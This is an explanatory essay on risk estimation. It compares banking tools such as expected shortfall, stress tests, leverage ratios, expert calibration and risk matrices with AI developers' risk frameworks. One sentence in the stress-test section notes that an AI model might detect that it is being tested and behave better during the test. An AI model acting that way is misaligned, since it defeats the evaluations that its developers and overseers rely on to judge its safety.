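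That framework applies to banks that use AI, not to the companies that develop it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers have an audit team that is insulated from peer pressure and can challenge management's decisions. Anthropic promises a more limited check, an outside reviewer when it removes important parts of a published risk report. But a reviewer who can only comment lacks the influence that the Federal Reserve considered essential.

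### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, such as the worst 2.5 per cent, so unlike VaR it reflects how bad those days are. If returns follow a normal distribution with an average of zero,

expected shortfall = V × σ × φ(z) / (1 − c)

where V is the portfolio's value, σ its daily volatility, c the confidence level, z the matching number of standard deviations and φ(z) the height of the normal curve at z. For the $100 million portfolio with a volatility of 1 per cent a day, the 97.5 per cent figure is

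$100 million × 0.01 × 0.0584 / 0.025 ≈ $2.34 million

This is almost the same as the portfolio's 99 per cent VaR of $2.33 million. A second portfolio that loses an average of $50 million on its worst 1 per cent of days, and behaves like the first on all other days, would have the same VaR but an expected shortfall of $21.3 million.

Expected shortfall also gives sensible results for the loans with a 0.8 per cent chance of default. At the 99 per cent level, it is $16 million when $20 million is lent to one borrower and $10.1 million when the money is split between two independent borrowers. VaR was zero for the single loan and $10 million for the split, which made splitting the money look riskier.

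The Basel Committee adopted expected shortfall for banks' trading models in 2016 and told banks to calculate it for a period of severe stress. Many countries have been slow to apply the new rules, and the European Union has put them off until 2027. Regulators still use VaR for backtesting, since counting the days when losses exceed VaR is easier than checking an average of a few extreme losses.

Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 per cent of days, depends on the scarcest data. In a year of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5 per cent is about six days, and if disasters come once in ten years, those six days will usually include none. Expected shortfall would not have protected UBS, because the bank had linked its mortgage tranches to a price history without any sudden losses. AI developers don't publish a distribution of possible harm, so they have no figures to average.

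### Stress tests

A stress test estimates the losses from a chosen disaster without estimating how likely the disaster is, so it can reveal losses that would occur together even if past data contain no example. In early 2009 American regulators tested the country's 19 largest banking groups against a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. They published the results for each bank, and investors became more willing to fund the banks. The test was only part of the reason, because the government had also promised to supply the capital if investors would not.

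Other stress tests were falsely reassuring because they left out important risks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. The test measured capital, but Dexia ran short of funding as lenders worried about its holdings of government debt. The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low or falling interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. It had not yet had to take the test, but passing would not have shown that it could withstand rising rates.

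AI developers do something similar to a bank stress test when they try to make a model misbehave before releasing it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can directly test for some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of an AI system. An AI model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which a bank can't do.

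### A limit that ignores risk models

The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures, however safe or risky they are. The Basel Committee's minimum is 3 per cent. A bank can't loosen this limit by underestimating a correlation or a default rate. At the end of 2006, UBS's core capital was about 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, which looked strong, but only about 1.7 per cent of its total assets. Under a 3 per cent minimum, UBS would have needed $1.5 billion of capital for its $50 billion of super senior tranches, even if their VaR was zero. UBS lost far more than that on the tranches, but they earned so little that the extra cost might have discouraged it from holding so many.

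In a 2012 speech called *The dog and the frisbee*, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared simple and complex measures for about 100 large international banks, using data from the end of 2006. Risk-based capital ratios did not reliably distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, but the simpler leverage ratio did. By their count, the number of calculations behind a large bank's capital requirement had grown from single figures to several million. They argued that when data are limited, complex rules fit the past closely but predict badly.

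Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) found in *Taking uncertainty seriously* that simple indicators often predicted individual bank failures in the global financial crisis better than complex ones. Decision trees with a few yes-or-no questions did about as well as statistical models that used more information.

This is good evidence that a more detailed measure isn't necessarily more accurate. But all these failures came from one crisis, so 100 banks provide far fewer than 100 independent tests. Most of the banks also faced no binding leverage limit in 2006, so they had little reason to manipulate their leverage ratios. The ratio might predict failure less well once regulators relied on it.

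Banks can game a simple leverage limit. With $3 billion of capital, a bank may hold $100 billion of government bonds or $100 billion of risky loans, and the loans pay more. Lehman Brothers made its leverage look lower in 2008 by moving about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. *Loan portfolio management and Liquidity Risk* (2023) lists as weaknesses of the leverage ratio that it creates bad incentives and covers only the balance sheet, but also cites an argument that the extra capital can make up for the extra risk.

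The case for combining risk-based rules with a leverage limit is stronger than the case for using either alone. *Does limited liability reduce leveraged risk?* (2022) cites research in which adding a leverage limit made bank failure less likely than under risk-based rules alone. The risk-based rules constrain a bank that makes too many risky loans, and the leverage limit constrains one that understates its risks. Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, sees the final Basel III rules as a move back towards simplicity. American regulators, by contrast, relaxed an extra leverage requirement for the largest banks in late 2025 because it discouraged those banks from trading safe government bonds.

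The closest equivalent in AI law is a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Developers that exceed these thresholds take on legal duties but may still build the models. The thresholds are hard to dispute, but a developer that learns to train more efficiently can build a more dangerous model while staying below them.

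### Ranges and how to act on them

A range or an order-of-magnitude band shows readers how little evidence supports an estimate. Touzet and colleagues describe a scheme for AI risks that sorts probabilities into bands because new or rare dangers have too little history for exact figures. One drawback is that nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, may fall into different bands. A more serious problem is that people make their ranges too narrow, as reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study complained.

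Stating a range makes no difference if everyone then acts on the middle of it. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a $10 billion accident. Its central estimate for that chance is 0.1 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.01 to 1 per cent. If p is the chance of an accident without the safeguard, the spending pays for itself when

p × 0.5 × $10 billion > $20 million

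or when p is above 0.4 per cent. On the central estimate, the safeguard saves an expected $5 million and isn't worth buying. At the upper end of the range it saves $50 million and clearly is. Using the upper end therefore reverses the decision for any safeguard that costs between $5 million and $50 million.

Part of that difference is arithmetic. If the range follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the average probability is about 0.27 per cent, because the high values pull it up, and the expected saving is $13 million. A company that cared only about average cost would buy the safeguard for $10 million but not for $20 million, and would have been wrong to use the central estimate when the price was $10 million. Paying $20 million would reflect extra caution, which may be reasonable when other people would bear most of the harm.

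The upper-end rule fails if people can win arguments by claiming to know less. Someone who raises the top of the range to 10 per cent can justify spending $500 million. The rule works only if the experts who supply the ranges have a reason to be honest and some record of accuracy.

### Testing the experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that provides such a record. Experts give ranges for the unknown quantities and for about ten quantities in their field whose true values the organisers already know. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges that should each have a 90 per cent chance of containing the truth, and only five do. An expert who judged uncertainty perfectly would do that badly about once in 600 attempts. Cooke's method multiplies a score for this accuracy by a score for giving narrow ranges. Experts with a higher product get more weight, and those whose accuracy is too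 low get none.

In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, about 70 per cent of the 322 experts had accuracy scores so low that a standard statistical test would reject the ranges they gave. Their professional standing had not revealed this, so some check on experts' estimates is needed.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined the same 33 studies to see whether the weights help. They set the weights using most of the known answers, then used the weighted estimates to predict the rest. On the score that combines accuracy and narrowness, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the studies. If the two methods performed equally well, the chance of such a result would be about one in 1,000.

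However, the advantage of Cooke's formula for combining experts' estimates came from its narrower ranges, and equal weighting was more accurate. Someone mainly worried about false precision might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting, so these studies support testing experts more strongly than they support using the formula.

For AI, it is hard to find questions with known answers that resemble the ones experts are asked to estimate. An expert who can predict next year's ransomware losses may have no special insight into engineered pandemics. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured procedures, training in judging uncertainty and varied panels of experts, but the developers' frameworks discussed earlier do not require experts to pass a test like Cooke's.

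### Changing the inputs and the model

Sensitivity analysis means changing an uncertain input to see how much the answer moves. An example in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is useful. An image-recognition model looks for flaws in X-rays of welds. Checking an image by hand costs £350, and an overlooked crack costs about £49,000 on average. In tests, the model passed two of 64 cracked welds as sound.

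One option is to use the model on every weld and call in a human inspector only when it flags a serious flaw. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that, if all flaws are cracks and inspectors never make mistakes, this is cheaper than having inspectors check every weld when more than 87.2 per cent of welds are sound.

Two missed cracks are too few to support a break-even point as exact as 87.2 per cent. They are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.4 to 11 per cent. As the miss rate rises across that range, the break-even point rises from below 40 per cent to about 94 per cent, if everything else stays the same. A builder who knows that 99 per cent of the welds are sound can use the model without worrying about this uncertainty, but one who expects 90 per cent to be sound should test more cracked welds first.

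Sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs to see how much the risk estimate moves, takes very little effort and helps analysts choose which input to study next. But they usually change one input at a time, so they miss the combined effect of errors in several inputs. The method also can't show the effect of anything the model leaves out.

Using several models with different structures can expose some omissions. In the 2018 M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 series of economic and other data, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of forecasting methods. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance suggested supplementing an uncertain model with others.

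Suppose three models estimate the yearly chance of an accident at one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 50. If each model is equally likely to be right, the overall chance is the ordinary average, about 0.7 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the most pessimistic model. The geometric mean, which Rasmussen's team used for control rods, would give 0.13 per cent. The disagreement between the models may be more informative than either figure, because it shows that the estimated risk depends on which model is right.

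Agreement between models is less informative when they share data, as UBS's VaR and stress tests did. The EU's Code of Practice calls for AI developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what that is. Until there is one, a developer can choose one convenient model and say it has complied.

### Registered predictions

A forecaster who writes down a prediction before seeing the result can't adjust it afterwards or forget it if it was wrong. The best evidence that this matters comes from Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin's study of large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After that, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other practices may have changed too, but an obvious explanation for at least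 part of this large fall is that researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the results.

AI developers could register predictions of how well their next model will do on dangerous tasks, or of how many attempted misuses they will find. Comparing these predictions with the results would show whether the people who made a one-in-a-million risk estimate tend to be surprised by their own models, though not whether the estimate was right. SaferAI's researchers have proposed registering predictions before uplift trials, but developers' frameworks do not typically require this.

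### Safety margins and expiry dates

A safety margin leaves room for errors that nobody has identified. Aircraft wings, for example, must bear 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke in a test at 1.45 times that load, and Airbus strengthened it. Without the margin, an error in the calculations could have left the wing too weak for the loads it would meet in service.

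The margin between an estimated probability and the limit should be larger when the estimate is more uncertain. Suppose the limit is one in 1,000 and the 90 per cent range runs from a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it. The central estimate then has to be one in 10,000 or lower for a 95 per cent chance that the true risk is within the limit. A margin based on past experience can be too small. LTCM's partners assumed correlations three times as high as those they had seen, but in the crisis correlations rose to seven times past levels.

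Airbus could measure a wing's safety margin by bending the wing until it broke, but an AI company can't measure its margin by causing a catastrophe. xAI promises a safety margin, as called for in the EU's Code of Practice, but outsiders can't judge whether it is enough without knowing the limit it applies to.

Risk estimates can be given expiry dates because an estimate that was right when it was made can become wrong. If a risk grows in proportion to an ability that doubles every six months, after a year the risk is four times the original estimate. Touzet and colleagues want developers to update their risk models continually as they learn from tests and incidents. The argument for expiry dates is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence that they improve decisions.

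An expiry date on a risk estimate works only if the decision based on the estimate lapses with it. JPMorgan temporarily raised its VaR limit in January 2012, but the bank introduced a new model before the higher limit expired, and nobody had to reduce the positions.

### Fixed prohibitions

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine probabilities with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the danger is. For example, an airliner must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, think AI needs the same combination.

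The strictest example is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which exists to keep water out of submarines and to make sure they can recover from flooding. To certify a submarine, engineers need evidence that someone else can verify, such as the results of a hull test or the records for a piece of steel. The programme doesn't accept probabilistic assessments, because nobody can verify them. Separate groups control the design, the materials and the testing, so that each can check the others.

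The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the year its SUBSAFE programme began. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better designs and training must explain some of this improvement, but the safety record is still among the strongest for any of these practices. Submarine engineers sometimes use probabilities for new technologies that have no track record. For example, researchers have estimated how likely lithium-ion batteries are to cause fires on conventional submarines.

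Touzet and colleagues argue that the probability of some AI disasters "must be zero" and that developers should prove it. They accept that this isn't possible yet, because people can use a general-purpose AI system in too many ways and the system may get around a rule. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove mathematically.

Such research could be very valuable, but a proof's assumptions about the system and the world might be false. A proof would therefore not reduce the probability to zero, and reporting it as zero would be an extreme case of false precision.

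A prohibition on an action is easier to verify than a guarantee about an outcome. Inspectors can check whether a company has released a model or connected it to a weapons system, and no one has to estimate how likely a disaster is. OpenAI's rule about halting development at a Critical threshold is partly such a prohibition, though it depends on OpenAI's own judgement. Fixed rules also forbid some harmless actions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that AI safety practices often don't match established risk management, so a rule borrowed from submarines may not have the supporting controls that made it work there.

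### Would words be safer?

Replacing numbers with words can avoid false precision, but it can also hide disagreement about how likely an event is. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the work, had meant a probability of about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

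The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10 per cent and "very likely" as one above 90 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to read sentences from its reports and say what probabilities the words conveyed. People disagreed widely, and their answers were typically too close to 50 per cent. They came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the words. Anthropic could likewise add a numerical range to its statement that pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

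Many organisations use a risk matrix instead, with categories of likelihood along one side and of harm along the other. Britain's National Risk Register and the International Civil Aviation Organization's safety manual both include one. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed mathematically that these matrices can mislead even when users categorise every risk correctly.

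Suppose a likelihood of 1 to 10 per cent is rated "medium" and anything above that "high", while harm of $1 million to $10 million is rated "medium". A 9 per cent chance of losing $9 million is medium on both scales and has an expected cost of $810,000. An 11 per cent chance of losing $1.1 million has an expected cost of only $121,000, but it gets a higher rating because its likelihood is "high". Two risks in the same cell can differ even more. A 1.1 per cent chance of losing $1.1 million is also medium on both scales, but its expected cost is $12,100, about one sixty-seventh of the first risk's.

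Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. When the rarer risks are also more severe, a matrix can rank them worse than chance. AI developers face that pattern, with many minor misuses and perhaps a very small chance of catastrophe.
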